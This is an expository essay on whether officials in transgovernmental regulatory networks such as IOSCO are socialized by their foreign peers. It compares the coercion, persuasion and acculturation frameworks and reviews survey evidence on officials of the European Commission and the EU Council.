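# How officials are socialized in transgovernmental regulatory networks

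## Regulators who work together across borders

A transgovernmental network is a standing arrangement in which officials of national agencies deal directly with their foreign counterparts, often with little supervision by foreign ministries. Examples include the Basel Committee for bank supervisors, the International Competition Network for competition authorities, and the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) for securities regulators, who police stock markets and investment funds. The same people tend to meet in these bodies year after year. Since the 1970s, some scholars have argued that these meetings lead officials to care what their foreign peers think and to adjust their conduct to keep those peers' respect. If they are right, some government actions stem from officials' wish to look good to foreign colleagues. Socialization is the general process by which members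 take on a group's norms, and acculturation is one variety of it, in which people conform because of pressure to fit in.

States create a treaty organization such as the World Trade Organization by ratifying an agreement. Their delegates speak for the government as a whole, and the rules they adopt can bind the state in law. A regulatory network usually has no founding treaty. *Coordination and Conflict* (Ahdieh, 2015) describes the typical participants as mid-level national officials in a specialized field, and places networks between treaty bodies and one-off acts of cooperation. For example, a securities commission sends its own staff to an IOSCO committee, and any instructions they have come from the commission.

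Regulators built networks partly because treaties had failed. Verdier (2009) recounts in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* that the first attempt at a global competition regime collapsed in 1947, that later attempts also failed, and that no world authority supervises international banks. Informal bodies have also multiplied at higher levels of government. Manulak and Snidal, in *The Supply of Informal International Governance*, count 27 informal intergovernmental organizations in 1990 and more than 140 since, while formal ones rose only from 320 to 340. The line between formal and informal bodies is blurry in practice. Slaughter (2004) expected networks to operate alongside traditional organizations and even inside them, and IOSCO, which is informal, has a secretariat in Madrid and four regional committees.

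Networks mostly produce soft law, meaning agreed standards that are not legally binding. A recent example is IOSCO's toolkit for supervising the use of AI in capital markets, which Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report Supervisory Toolkit for AI use in Capital Markets* (2026) describes as non-binding and non-prescriptive. Networks also produce memoranda of understanding, in which agencies agree to help each other with investigations, and peer reviews, which check members' rules and practice against the agreed standards. They train people too, and IOSCO's newest programme reached more than 3,600 supervisory staff in 2025.

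No network can pass a law, fine a bank or overrule a minister. Verdier and another legal scholar, Chris Brummer, go further and argue that networks have little to offer wherever national interests conflict. Ahdieh sets out their reasoning with a game called the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, worth 4 to each, or either can catch a hare alone, worth 1. A hunter who goes for the stag while the other chases a hare ends up with −1. The stag is the better choice on average once a hunter puts the chance of the other's cooperation, *p*, above 40 percent (the stag is worth 5*p* − 1 on average, the hare always 1), and regular meetings are a good way to raise that estimate. Brummer objects that much of financial regulation is not a stag hunt. An offshore centre that attracts business with light rules loses by adopting strict ones, however much its regulators trust their colleagues.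 Verdier adds that a network of specialists cannot compensate the loser, because it has nothing to offer outside its specialty.

Ahdieh replies that regulatory problems often involve both conflict and coordination. Countries that disagree about which accounting standard is best may still prefer a common standard to none, and a network can help them settle on one. The socialization argument goes further than either position. It implies that the stakes can change, at least for the officials taking part, because an official who would lose face by holding out has a reason to give way that is separate from the country's payoffs.

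### One year in IOSCO

IOSCO has no treaty and no formal status in international law. Van der Heijden (2020), in *Transnational networks and domestic agencies*, notes that agencies join voluntarily and that the budget and core staff are small, although the members together cover more than 95 percent of the world's stock markets. Employees of national agencies do the work in committees and working groups. IOSCO's recent revision of its principles for valuing investment funds shows how this work proceeds from start to finish.

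IOSCO took up fund valuation because funds, including those open to ordinary savers, increasingly hold private assets, which rarely trade and are hard to price, while the existing principles dated from 2007 and 2013. According to IOSCO's *2026 Work Program* (2026), the Board sets priorities using an annual risk outlook, discussions in the standing committees and a yearly report from affiliate members. The Committee for Investment Management handled the valuation work. If socialization happens anywhere in IOSCO, it is most likely in a committee like this, where specialists from different countries return to the same text over many months.

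In November 2025 IOSCO published a draft of its valuation report for public comment until 2 February 2026. The annual meeting took place online over several days in May. According to IOSCO's own account, carried in Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Concludes 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026), the Presidents' Committee used its session to discuss retail investors in the digital world. This committee is the nearest thing to a plenary, since it includes the heads of all ordinary and associate member agencies. The much smaller Board approved the valuation report and four others. Most of the agencies that would have to decide what to do with the new recommendations have no seat on the Board.

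IOSCO published the report on 1 June 2026, replacing the two older sets of principles. Hedge Fund Law Report's *IOSCO Issues Final Report on Valuing Open-End Funds* (2026) pointed out that it did not change the regulatory perimeter in EU member states. In Luxembourg, where a great many funds are domiciled, the financial regulator, the CSSF, issued a notice, *IOSCO publishes Final report on Valuing Collective Investment Schemes (CIS)* (2026), telling firms that the report existed, what it was for and where to find it. Issuing a notice takes an agency almost no effort, but whether it can go further, for example by telling fund managers how they must value private loans, depends on its legal powers. Changing the law requires ministers and a parliament.

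Networks check later, sometimes years later, how members have applied agreed standards. IOSCO's plans for 2026 included reviews of how members apply its older principles on enforcement and market intermediaries, and a first round of regular reviews on crypto-assets. In such reviews, an agency that has done little may have to explain itself to colleagues.

The multilateral memorandum of understanding, under which securities regulators exchange information for investigations, is a somewhat harder instrument. An agency must meet certain requirements before it can sign, and 131 had signed by February 2026. Some signed more than a decade before others, and researchers have tried to explain why using data on the ties between agencies.

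### The foreign reference group

The idea that such contacts might alter an official's loyalties goes back to Keohane and Nye's *Transgovernmental Relations and International Organizations* (1974). Political scientists at the time mostly treated states as single actors. Keohane and Nye objected that parts of different governments often deal with each other directly, without close control by cabinets or chief executives. They argued that personal contacts among officials and quarrels between departments at home make this easier. They also suggested that officials who meet repeatedly may come to define their roles "partly in relation to their transnational reference group" (quoted in van der Heijden). A reference group is the people whose opinion someone uses to judge their own conduct. For a bank supervisor, it might be the minister, the banks, office colleagues, or supervisors in other countries.

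The two scholars were well connected and drew their evidence from conversations with participants, testimony to legislatures, newspaper reports and other people's case studies. This evidence shows fairly well that officials work with foreigners against other parts of their own government, but it is much weaker on why they do so. One footnote cites a 1969 United Nations study which found that departmental ministers, such as ministers of agriculture at the UN's food agency, pressed for policies that contradicted their own government's line on the UN system. Foreign colleagues may have influenced these ministers, but the ministers could equally have been seeking more for their own departments' interests, as they do at home.

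In 2002 the legal scholar Kal Raustiala provided firmer evidence on the subject with a study of networks in securities, competition and environmental regulation, based partly on interviews with regulators. He found that rules spread through the networks from strong regulators to weaker ones, which brought national policies closer together. Slaughter reports his findings at length in *A New World Order* (2004). One securities regulator told Raustiala that a main result of the US Securities and Exchange Commission's networking was to spread the "regulatory gospel" of American securities law. The Commission trained hundreds of foreign regulators and signed memoranda with their agencies. When an agency lacked the legal powers to copy American practice, the Commission generally asked it to obtain legislation.

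Raustiala's explanation drew on the economics of telephone networks, arguing that the more agencies take part in joint enforcement, the more each gains from having compatible rules. He also found that a dominant regulator made convergence on its own model more likely. Neither process requires officials to care what others think of them. A regulator could copy the American rulebook because it was the only complete one available, or because American markets were too big to ignore. Slaughter cautioned that nobody yet had good evidence of how far rules in these fields had converged, or of how much the networks had contributed.

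Slaughter made the fullest case that peer pressure works in these networks. She called networks "bearers of reputation" because they spread news of how each member behaves and provide a setting in which reputation matters. Drawing on research on close-knit groups such as diamond merchants, she argued that small groups with shared values and frequent face-to-face meetings can enforce norms without law, by ostracizing stubborn members and bringing cooperative ones closer to the centre. Her leading example was the Basel Committee, which is small and selective by design. IOSCO's 2025 annual meeting was much larger, with close to 500 senior representatives gathering in Doha for three days, according to IOSCO. But Slaughter noted that large networks contain smaller committees where the same forces could work.

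Slaughter was open about how much of this was conjecture. She discussed socialization mostly in the half of the chapter on what networks could do if governments built them for the purpose, and wrote that she could at best "generalize from clusters of examples". *Disaggregated Sovereignty*, her article of the same year, is less tentative and lists incentives to earn a good reputation among the things networks already provide. Critics who fear rule by unelected experts also assume the effect is real, but they object to it. Perhaps her most telling example concerns judges. Richard Goldstone, a South African judge, recalled that colleagues under apartheid were readier to assert their independence when observers from the American Bar Association sat in the courtroom. His recollection is not a measurement, but it does describe people acting differently in front of professional peers. It does not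 show whether they continued to do so after the observers left.

### The steps the argument needs

Together, these three writings imply a sequence of steps leading from meetings between officials to changes in how a state behaves. None of them sets out the sequence in quite this form, but the claim depends on every step.

1. **Repeated contact.** The same officials have to meet often enough to know one another. An agency that sends someone new each time, or sends nobody, drops out here.
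2. **A reference group.** Officials must begin to judge themselves by what their foreign colleagues think. Plenty of people attend meetings for years and still look only to their minister, or to the firms that may one day employ them.
3. **Pressure on the official.** The group has to hold a view, notice who departs from it, and let the person feel it. Slaughter doubted that networks would often punish anyone, because representatives of different countries are reluctant to censure one another. She put more hope in the wish to be admitted.
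4. **Changed belief or conduct.** The official may come to hold the norm as their own, or may only play the part that the group expects. They may also put up with the disapproval and change nothing.
5. **Agency action.** A converted official still has to move the agency. The specialist on the committee is often not the person who decides, and the agency may lack the powers or the staff.
6. **Government conduct.** Where a new rule needs a minister or a parliament, either can refuse. A government can also adopt the rule and then leave it unenforced, a gap that scholars call decoupling.

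Each step can fail even if all the earlier ones succeed, so small chances of failure accumulate. If, for illustration, each of the five transitions after the first step succeeds four times in five, the whole sequence succeeds about one time in three.

A second difficulty is that the last step can happen without the ones before it. Van der Heijden lists several reasons why regulators might have signed IOSCO's memorandum that don't involve peer pressure. It solved a practical problem, it grew more useful as others joined, and the financial crisis may have pushed agencies to cooperate. Powerful regulators may also have pressed weaker ones to sign. Self-selection is another possibility, since agencies may send people to these meetings who already agree with the views they will hear. A study showing only that a network's members ended up with similar rules covers the first and last steps, and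 the four in between need separate evidence.

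## How acculturation differs from coercion and persuasion

A securities commission may copy a foreign rule because it fears losing business, because its staff now think the rule is a good one, or because every commission they respect already has it. The written rule looks the same in each case. Goodman and Jinks (2004), in *How to Influence States*, called these causes coercion, persuasion and acculturation. They were studying how treaties might get governments to respect human rights, and most of their evidence concerns whole states. But they argue that what a state does reflects the socialization of the people who act for it, so their definitions apply to a bank supervisor or a securities lawyer with little adjustment.

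### The three mechanisms

Coercion works through material rewards and penalties. A government that ties aid to a new banking law, or bars banks whose home supervisor is lax, makes it expensive for other governments to refuse. Officials who give in can still think the law is bad. Goodman and Jinks (2013), in *Socializing States*, renamed this mechanism "material inducement", which is a better name because the mechanism includes grants as well as sanctions.

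People who are persuaded weigh a claim and accept it, and from then on they comply because the norm seems right. In *International Law and State Socialization*, Goodman and Jinks (2005) describe persuaders as acting strategically, framing a norm in whatever way will win it the most acceptance. For example, a supervisor who wants banks to hold more capital might talk about taxpayers in one country and savers in another.

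In the same reply, Goodman and Jinks define acculturation as the process by which people adopt the beliefs and conduct of the culture around them without actively assessing the merits or the material costs and benefits of conforming. An official needs only to see that a group they care about holds the norm. Goodman and Jinks add that acculturated people still think. An official may think hard about how a vote will look to colleagues, or about what a modern regulator is expected to do, without considering whether the rule is good or what its material costs will be.

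Goodman and Jinks read Slaughter and Raustiala as writing about persuasion. That reading fits the American training courses for foreign regulators, but not Slaughter's example of the diamond merchants. A merchant ostracized by the others soon goes out of business, so that case is largely coercion. An official ostracized by foreign colleagues normally keeps the job and the salary, and loses mainly company and respect. If the official conforms to avoid that loss, the mechanism is acculturation. Raustiala's own explanation is that agencies gain from having compatible rules. This arguably falls outside all three mechanisms, because nobody has to influence an agency that finds the common rule useful.

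### Pressure from inside and outside

Acculturation includes several smaller processes. One is mimicry, as when a new agency with no policy on crypto-assets copies the policy of an established one. Another is identification, which means seeing oneself as a member of a group and acting as its members do. A third is status-seeking, which means trying to gain the group's esteem, or at least not to lose it.

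Some of the pressure comes from the official's own mind. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of acting against one's self-image. An official who thinks of herself as a serious regulator may find it unpleasant to defend a position that serious regulators reject, even alone in her office. People also feel the comfort of belonging when they agree with a group they value. The rest of the pressure comes from other people, who can shame a colleague in a meeting, shun them by leaving them out of the drafting group, or show public approval. An official may also respond to disapproval they have only imagined.

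Goodman and Jinks expect people to conform more as the group becomes more important to them, as they have more exposure to it, and as it grows larger. A regulatory network can be strong on one of these conditions and weak on another. The Basel Committee's members see a lot of one another but are few, while IOSCO's many agency heads meet only briefly. The theory has no rule for weighing one condition against another.

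Goodman and Jinks treat social penalties such as shaming and shunning as coercion only when people fear them for their material results. Suppose the head of a securities commission dreads a critical peer review. She is responding to coercion if she dreads it because investors will read it and move their money, but to acculturation if she dreads having to face her colleagues at the next meeting.

This definition is clear but hard to apply. An official's standing among foreign peers often brings material benefits, such as a post at an international organization or a consultancy after retirement. The official may not know whether the standing or the benefits matter more, and has some reason not to say.

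### Britain and the Genocide Convention

In their 2005 reply, Goodman and Jinks discuss a case that one of their critics had raised against them, Britain's handling of the Genocide Convention, drawing on a study by the legal historian Brian Simpson. British officials at first thought the treaty unnecessary because genocide was already a crime under international law. No other state was so dismissive, and Simpson records that the British position became embarrassing. Britain voted for the text after the attorney general, Hartley Shawcross, telegraphed the foreign secretary in December 1948 to warn that it would otherwise be in a minority with the Slav states and South Africa.

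Goodman and Jinks read this as acculturation. The officials were worried about Britain's standing among other countries, and the evidence does not show them weighing the merits of banning genocide, which they had accepted all along. This reading is reasonable, but the telegram also suggests other motives. Shawcross wrote that Britain would face "severe and, I think myself, justified criticism both in the Assembly and at home". "Justified" suggests that he agreed with the critics, and "at home" suggests that he was also concerned about British voters. A later memorandum warned that staying out would hand the Communists useful propaganda, which is a concern about Cold War advantage as much as about respect.

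Later events support Goodman and Jinks rather better. When Britain was considering ratification in 1952, 38 states had accepted the convention, but the United States had not, and British officials cited the American absence as a reason to wait. The pressure to join weakened when the countries that Britain compared itself with no longer agreed, even though the case for banning genocide had not changed. However, ratification also raised a new domestic difficulty that could explain the delay, because the Home Office feared for Britain's extradition arrangements.

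Harold Koh argued that acculturation is halfway between coercion and persuasion, with the norm only partly accepted. Goodman and Jinks answer that acculturation is a process that can end in complete acceptance. Someone can believe wholeheartedly that central banks should be independent because that is what modern countries do, without ever having weighed the arguments. Goodman and Jinks call outward conformity without private belief acculturation's "footprint". It is good evidence against persuasion, because a persuaded person would also believe in private, but it is not part of the definition of acculturation. An official who complies to get a loan also conforms in public and doubts in private, so a researcher who finds this pattern must still rule out coercion.

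### Checkel and Johnston

Checkel (2005), in *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe*, classified similar processes differently, as strategic calculation, role playing and normative suasion. In strategic calculation, people adjust their conduct to rewards and penalties, which may be social as well as material. In role playing, they learn what others expect of someone in their position and do it, whether or not they agree. In normative suasion, they are persuaded by argument and come to hold the norm as their own. Checkel (2004), in *Social Mechanisms and the Quality of Cooperation*, had linked persuasion to the deepest form of cooperation, a shift in preferences or identity.

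Checkel also uses "socialization" more strictly than Goodman and Jinks do. *Socialization and Organized Political Violence* (Checkel 2013) defines it as inducting people into a community's norms and rules, with internalization as the endpoint. By this definition, officials who follow the norms only because they calculate that it benefits them have not been socialized. Checkel adds that early researchers mostly studied children and treated them as passive, whereas a 45-year-old is less malleable and may actively resist. Most delegates to regulatory committees are much closer to that age and already hold professional views when they arrive.

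Johnston, in *Social States* (2008), used a third set of terms (mimicking, social influence and persuasion) and tested them on China's part in international security bodies. Mimicking is copying others in an unfamiliar setting because it is an easy and fairly safe way to get by. Social influence works through social rewards and punishments, such as status and shaming. An official under social influence votes with everyone else in the room while still thinking they are wrong, whereas a persuaded official comes to think they are right.

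| What moves the official | Goodman and Jinks | Checkel | Johnston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material reward or penalty | Coercion, later "material inducement" | Strategic calculation | Outside the three processes |
| Wish for approval, fear of disapproval | Acculturation (status-seeking) | Strategic calculation, if the official weighs it up | Social influence |
| Copying others when unsure what to do | Acculturation (mimicry) | Closest to role playing | Mimicking |
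| Doing what the position seems to require | Acculturation (identification) | Role playing | Social influence or mimicking |
| Being convinced on the merits | Persuasion | Normative suasion | Persuasion |

The row on approval is the most problematic. Goodman and Jinks count an official who votes with the committee to keep its good opinion as acculturated, while Checkel counts the same official as a strategic calculator, in the same class as one who votes for money. Two researchers could therefore agree on every fact about this official and still disagree about whether socialization occurred.

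Real bodies also mix the mechanisms. In *The Janus Face of Brussels*, Lewis found all three of Checkel's mechanisms in a single committee of EU ambassadors. In the conclusion to the collection of studies that Checkel's 2005 article introduced, Zürn and Checkel interpreted each study twice to connect two theories, one assuming that people pursue their interests rationally and the other that social norms shape what they want. Their interpretations also show how often the same facts fit both theories, even when the researchers were looking for the difference.

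### Four situations that separate them

Compliance looks the same from outside whether it results from coercion, persuasion, or acculturation, so observers have to distinguish the three by when compliance stops. Their definitions imply different conduct in four situations.

If a committee checks whether a country has adopted a rule but never whether inspectors apply it, officials' peers cannot see what they do. Persuaded officials apply the rule anyway. Officials who care only about looking good neglect it. Coerced officials also neglect it, unless whoever controls the penalty has a separate way of finding out, as a lender with its own auditors might. Acculturation through internal pressure looks the same as persuasion here, because a supervisor who would feel like a fraud for ignoring the rule also keeps applying it unseen.

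Coercion, persuasion and acculturation have different effects once an official leaves the post. A persuaded official still believes in the rule and may argue for it in a new job at the finance ministry, while an acculturated official gradually adopts the outlook of the new colleagues. At the old agency, if there is a material penalty for breaking the rule, the successor faces the same penalty and will probably carry on as before. Persuasion and acculturation have to be repeated with the successor, unless the old official wrote the norm into the agency's manuals or taught it to the staff.

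Compliance should end without material penalties if it depends on coercion, but continue if it comes from persuasion or acculturation. This is harder to test than it sounds because researchers can seldom be sure that no penalty exists. A country may face market penalties even if no government has threatened it, and an agency may expect a penalty that nobody intended to impose.

The three are easiest to tell apart when an official's peers change their view. Acculturated officials follow the group, with some delay, even if nobody has given them a new reason. Persuaded officials keep their position until someone answers the argument that convinced them, and may end up in the minority. Coerced officials follow whoever controls the money. However, groups usually change their view for a reason, such as a banking crisis, and the same reason might persuade the official directly. An official can also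 sensibly treat the agreement of forty experienced supervisors as evidence, and one who defers to them on those grounds is weighing the merits, if only at second hand. The clearest case would be a group whose opinion shifted because its membership changed, without any new facts.

An official who agreed with the group before joining it behaves like a persuaded one in all four situations. Both comply when no one is watching and without the threat of a penalty, keep their view after leaving, and do not change it when the group does. The four tests therefore cannot detect self-selection, which only evidence of what the official thought before joining can reveal.

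### A numerical illustration

A simple inequality shows how standing and material pressure can combine. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has estimated them for real officials. Suppose that an official complies with a standard if

*p* × *s* + *m* > *k*

Here *p* is the chance that foreign peers notice a failure to comply, *s* is the standing the official would lose if they noticed, *m* is the material penalty for not complying, and *k* is the trouble compliance causes the official at home, such as quarrels with banks or the minister. Let *s* = 5, *m* = 1 and *k* = 3.

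If peers notice one failure in five, so that *p* = 0.2, the left side is 0.2 × 5 + 1 = 2. That is less than 3, so the official does not comply. If the network then starts regular peer reviews and *p* rises to 0.5, the left side becomes 3.5 and the official complies. The threshold is *p* = 0.4. The official's conduct changes only because the reviews make it more visible, since nobody has raised a penalty or offered a new argument.

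With the reviews in place but no material penalty, the left side falls to 2.5 and the official stops complying. With the penalty but no peers, the left side is only 1. Neither pressure is enough alone, so compliance can't be attributed to just one of them. If a study removed the penalty and compliance collapsed, it would be wrong to conclude that standing had never mattered.

The four situations can also be expressed as changes in the terms. If peers cannot see the conduct, *p* is zero. If the official leaves for a job where these peers' opinions no longer matter, *s* is much smaller. If the peers come to disapprove of the standard, complying lowers the official's standing, and the first term turns negative. Persuasion would need another term for the value of doing what one thinks right, and that term would not depend on *p* or *m*. Internal pressure also needs its own term, since dissonance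 is uncomfortable whether or not anyone is watching. With *p* back at 0.2, an internal-pressure term above 1 would be enough to make the official comply.

In much acculturation, the official never makes this comparison. Goodman and Jinks accept that social and cognitive pressures motivate people, as gains and losses do, but deny that people calculate these pressures precisely. They suggest that under some conditions people "hoard" social legitimacy and cognitive comfort, taking what they can get without weighing what they give up for it. Often people simply take a model for granted. A lawyer drafting a statute for a new securities regulator may give the regulator an independent board because other securities regulators have one, without ever considering that the ministry could run it.

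This tacit conformity reacts differently to events. If the domestic cost in the example rises from 3 to 4 while *p* stays at 0.5, a calculating official stops conforming, because the left side is only 3.5. The lawyer with the standard template carries on, because the cost was never part of the decision. The lawyer might change course if a minister asked why the board has to be independent at all. The lawyer would then have to find reasons or count costs, and the conformity would no longer be tacit.

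Goodman and Jinks also claim that acculturation, though slow, produces lasting habits, and that coercion and persuasion struggle to sustain change without some of it. Their term covers both officials who have stopped questioning how they behave and officials who behave well to win approval. The claim about lasting habits is plausible for the first group but less plausible for the second, whose good behaviour should last about as long as they have an audience. Claims about how long acculturation lasts should therefore distinguish between the two groups.

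### How to build an organization around each mechanism

Goodman and Jinks separated the mechanisms because they wanted to know how to design treaties. They examined whether to put conditions on membership, how precise to make the obligations, and how to enforce them. They argue that designing for acculturation leads to recommendations that contradict conventional wisdom in human rights law.

The three approaches conflict most over membership. Under coercion, an organization should withhold admission until the applicant complies. Acculturation favours admitting laggards, since people feel most pressure to fit in with a group they already deal with, and Goodman and Jinks therefore see advantages in open membership. Persuasion also requires including doubters, but works best in a group small enough for real discussion. The case for open membership is more complicated in regulatory networks.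 Slaughter hoped that regulators would change because they wanted to be admitted, but they have no such incentive if a network admits everyone. A network that admits many laggards at once may also adopt their norms.

The other critic, José Alvarez, asked whether organizations built on social pressure might let powerful states impose their own habits. Goodman and Jinks reply that sanctions are a greater imposition. They add that women's suffrage and decolonization spread in the same pattern as norms that suited the powerful, and that powerful states often adopt human rights norms late. This reply is weaker for financial regulation. Raustiala found that rules spread from strong regulators to weak ones. If the most admired members of a network also have the largest markets, other members' wish to be like them will spread rules in the same direction as economic power does.

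Coercion needs precise rules, because it is hard to justify a penalty for breaking a vague one. Persuasion can work with a general principle, and may work better with one, because officials who decide for themselves what it requires at home can come to see the result as their own. Vague rules both help and hinder acculturation. A loose standard lets a hesitant agency join easily and start to think of itself as a member in good standing. But colleagues can disapprove only of a lapse they recognize, and a non-prescriptive text such as IOSCO's toolkit on AI makes lapses hard to identify. In terms of the inequality, a vague rule lowers both *k* and *p*. An organization might therefore start with loose standards and tighten them once members are used to being judged by them, although members who joined because the standards were loose may vote to keep them that way.

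Coercion enforces standards through penalties large enough to outweigh the domestic drawbacks of compliance, while persuasion uses training, evidence and patient discussion. Acculturation relies on making conduct visible to people whose opinions matter to officials, through peer reviews, published lists of signatories and public praise. These methods are hard to combine. Officials who have to defend their record in public tend to harden their positions, which hinders persuasion, while frank private discussions hide from outsiders which agencies are lagging. A fine can lead an agency to treat a violation as a fee it is willing to pay rather than a matter of professional shame. Publicity can also weaken acculturation, because a review showing that most members have ignored a standard can make an agency less embarrassed about its own failure.

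## Whether membership changes what officials believe

An organization designed to persuade or acculturate its members can succeed only if membership changes them. Researchers have surveyed EU officials, national delegates in Brussels and civil servants in Morocco to find out whether it does. Their main difficulty has been ruling out self-selection.

### How self-selection imitates change

Suppose a survey measures support for a network's norms on a scale from 1 to 7. Officials who belong to the network average 5, and similar officials outside it average 4. The invented figures below show two histories that would produce this result.

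| | Before joining | At the survey | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership changes people: members | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| Membership changes people: outsiders | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Believers join: members | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Believers join: outsiders | 4 | 4 | 0 |

A single survey can't distinguish the two histories, because the scores at the time of the survey are the same in both. In a panel study, researchers question the same people at least twice, so they can also see how the scores changed. They still need outsiders for comparison, because something else, such as a financial crisis, might have raised everybody's score over the same years. They subtract the outsiders' change from the members' change, a method called difference-in-differences. The result is 1 in the first history and 0 in the second.

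People also select themselves out. If five of ten recruits score 5 for support and the other five score 3, the average is 4. If four of the low scorers resign over the next decade, the average rises to 4.7 without anyone changing their mind. In a survey comparing newcomers with veterans, ten years' service would appear to raise support by 0.7 points. Selection can also hide a real change. If each year's recruits are more supportive than the previous year's, veterans who have become more supportive may look no different from newcomers.

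### Senior officials of the European Commission

The European Commission, the EU's executive, is where membership should be most likely to change what officials believe. The Commission proposes EU laws, recruits its own staff and requires them to serve the European interest instead of their home country's. Its staff work there every day, unlike the members of an IOSCO committee. Hooghe (2005) reasoned in *Several Roads Lead to International Norms, but Few Via International Socialization* that if the Commission could not shape its employees' preferences, other international organizations were unlikely to do better.

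Hooghe surveyed the Commission's most senior permanent officials twice. Between July 1995 and February 1997, she interviewed them for eighty minutes on average and gave them a questionnaire, which 105 out of 204 completed. From September 2001 to February 2002, she sent the questionnaire by post, and 93 out of 230 replied. To measure support for supranationalism, the view that European institutions should lead the EU, she asked whether the member states should be its central pillars and whether the Commission should become its government. She combined the answers into a scale from 1 to 7.

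The Commission officials were more pro-European than national elites or the public. Averaged over thirteen policy areas, 65 percent of the officials wanted decisions made at the European level, compared with 56 percent of national elites and 53 percent of the public. To find out why, Hooghe used regression to estimate how much each characteristic of an official mattered, holding the others constant. Each extra year in the Commission went with a rise of only 0.014 points, too little to distinguish from zero. At that rate, she calculated, an official who started at the neutral score of 4 would take 71 years to reach 5.

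National background mattered far more. For otherwise average officials, the model predicted a score of 3.8 if they came from one of the most centralized countries and 5.7 if from one of the most federal. Hooghe suggests that people who grow up in Belgium or Germany, where regions and the centre share power, find it natural to share power with Brussels too. Officials who had spent longer in a national civil service were slightly less supranational.

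Length of service did seem to affect the attitudes of the 78 officials who had joined before they turned thirty. Each year of service was associated with a rise of 0.077 points, so a neutral official would need about thirteen years to move up by one point. Hooghe attributes this to the primacy effect, the tendency of new experiences to affect people most when they have few earlier ones to compare them with. She found no sign that attitudes changed fastest in the first years after joining. Recently appointed officials told her that they had spent their first months learning how the institution worked. Most delegates to regulatory networks start after thirty, so the estimate for all officials is probably a better guide to how they would respond.

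However, both estimates come from comparing different people. Officials who joined in their twenties and had thirty years' service in 1996 had arrived in the mid-1960s, having grown up during the Second World War or its aftermath. One older Dutch official told Hooghe that people of that generation would do anything to avoid another war. Part of the 0.077 could therefore be a difference between generations. Part could also be due to doubters leaving, since more than half of the people Hooghe interviewed in the first round had left the Commission by September 2001.

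Hooghe looked for self-selection by asking officials why they had joined. About a quarter spoke of European integration as an ideal. More, 39 percent, mentioned building a career, and others said their government or professional contacts had encouraged them to apply. She concludes that only a minority self-selected. This evidence is useful, but it relies on officials' memories, often decades later, and someone who joined for the career may already have been pro-European.

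She also tested whether material interests shaped officials' views. They had little to do with views on supranationalism, perhaps because few officials could tell how a more supranational Europe would affect their own jobs. They mattered more for the norm that officials should be independent of their home governments, which bears directly on promotion. In 1996, support for this norm was about 0.9 points lower for each step up a three-step scale of how well an official's compatriots had organized themselves in Brussels. Officials with strong national networks stood to lose an advantage if nationality stopped counting. The pattern had disappeared by 2002, after the Commission had resigned over allegations of fraud and its successor had begun to rewrite the rules on appointments.

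### National delegates in the Council

The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws, is a closer parallel to a regulatory network because its delegates remain national officials. In *Multiple Embeddedness and Socialization in Europe*, Beyers (2005) studied delegates to the Council's working groups, which sit below the committee of ambassadors that Lewis observed.

Beyers asked how delegates thought they ought to act and distinguished two roles. In the supranational role, a delegate looks for solutions in the common European interest, and in the intergovernmental role, a delegate represents the home state. The study measured the two separately, so a delegate could score high on both. This is an improvement on a single scale, which would count a French official who became more European in outlook as less French, even if that were untrue.

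Beyers found that extensive exposure to Brussels did not necessarily make delegates more supranational, and that their circumstances at home had more influence. If contact socializes people, delegates who had attended for longer, met more often and spent more time on the work should have been more supranational. The earlier version of the paper even reports that less involved delegates were more likely to combine the two roles.

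Beyers discusses several reasons why contact might have so little effect. Delegates can learn a great deal about the EU without coming to like it more. They also retain habits from their home ministry and fall back on them in unfamiliar surroundings. Domestic conditions can also produce a European outlook. A delegate whose ministry sends vague instructions has more freedom to pursue a common solution, and one who thinks the ministry is badly run may welcome European decisions as a way around it. A researcher who looked only at events in Brussels could easily mistake either of these effects for socialization.

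Selection can also work in the opposite direction from the invented example. Full-time delegates had reached their posts by a noticeably different route from part-timers, and Beyers raises the possibility that governments send people with strong domestic networks to keep control over what happens in Brussels. If governments give the most time-consuming posts to the officials they most trust to defend the national position, heavily involved delegates will start out less supranational than the rest. Contact could then make them more supranational and still leave them looking no different from part-timers. The finding is therefore evidence against a large effect of contact, but a modest effect is still possible.

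### The reply from East Anglia

Other researchers disputed the idea that officials' views come mainly from home. Trondal (2006), in *An Institutional Perspective on Representation*, argued that the Commission's formal structure and officials' ties inside it help determine which roles they adopt. Two studies in 2016 and 2018, by a group centred on the University of East Anglia, posed the larger challenge.

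Connolly and Kassim, in *'Supranationalism' in Question*, objected that senior managers are not typical of the Commission's staff. In March 2014 they and their colleagues emailed a survey to 31,280 employees of every grade, and 5,545 (17.7 percent) replied. Respondents placed themselves on a scale from 0 (a union of sovereign states) to 10 (a supranational European state), and the average was 5.85. Staff from the most and least federal countries differed by 2 points, and staff with the longest and shortest service by 1.72, so time in the Commission seemed to matter nearly as much as national background.

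This gap may not reflect socialization. Connolly and Kassim write that more recent recruits were more likely to support a supranational Europe and that the effect diminished with years of service. Support might rise quickly at first and then level off, as socialization theory predicts, but it might also be that newcomers arrive enthusiastic and become less so, or that the Commission has been hiring keener people.

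Staff on temporary and short-term contracts provide stronger evidence. They were less likely than permanent policy staff to say that commitment to Europe had drawn them to the Commission. Yet after Connolly and Kassim allowed for other differences, these staff were more likely to say that they saw their role as working for the interests of the EU. Connolly and Kassim infer that the job had changed them. That is possible, but 90 percent of all staff agreed with the statement about their role, which took its wording from the Commission's staff regulations. Employees can agree with it just because they know their job description, which is closer to Checkel's role playing than to a change of belief.

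Murdoch, Kassim and colleagues, in *Do International Institutions Matter?*, came closer to the panel study the problem requires. They used surveys of the Commission's policy staff from 2008 and 2014, which received 1,901 and 2,209 replies. Because the surveys were anonymous, they searched for replies that agreed exactly on age, gender, nationality, education, department and year of entry, and found 165 people who appeared to have answered both times. No reply had more than one match, so most of the pairs are probably genuine.

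Comparing officials with their earlier selves controls for everything about them that stays fixed, including the convictions they brought to the job. To separate the Commission's influence from events that affected all staff, Murdoch and colleagues used a reorganization in 2010 and 2011, when the Commission split some departments and merged others. They expected this to interrupt socialization by breaking up working relationships and making staff feel let down. They used Hooghe's two questions about the EU's leadership, with answers from 1 to 5. Support for supranationalism rose by 0.161 points among officials whose departments stayed intact and fell by 0.163 among those whose departments did not. The difference of 0.324 was statistically significant, although neither change alone was significant at the usual level.

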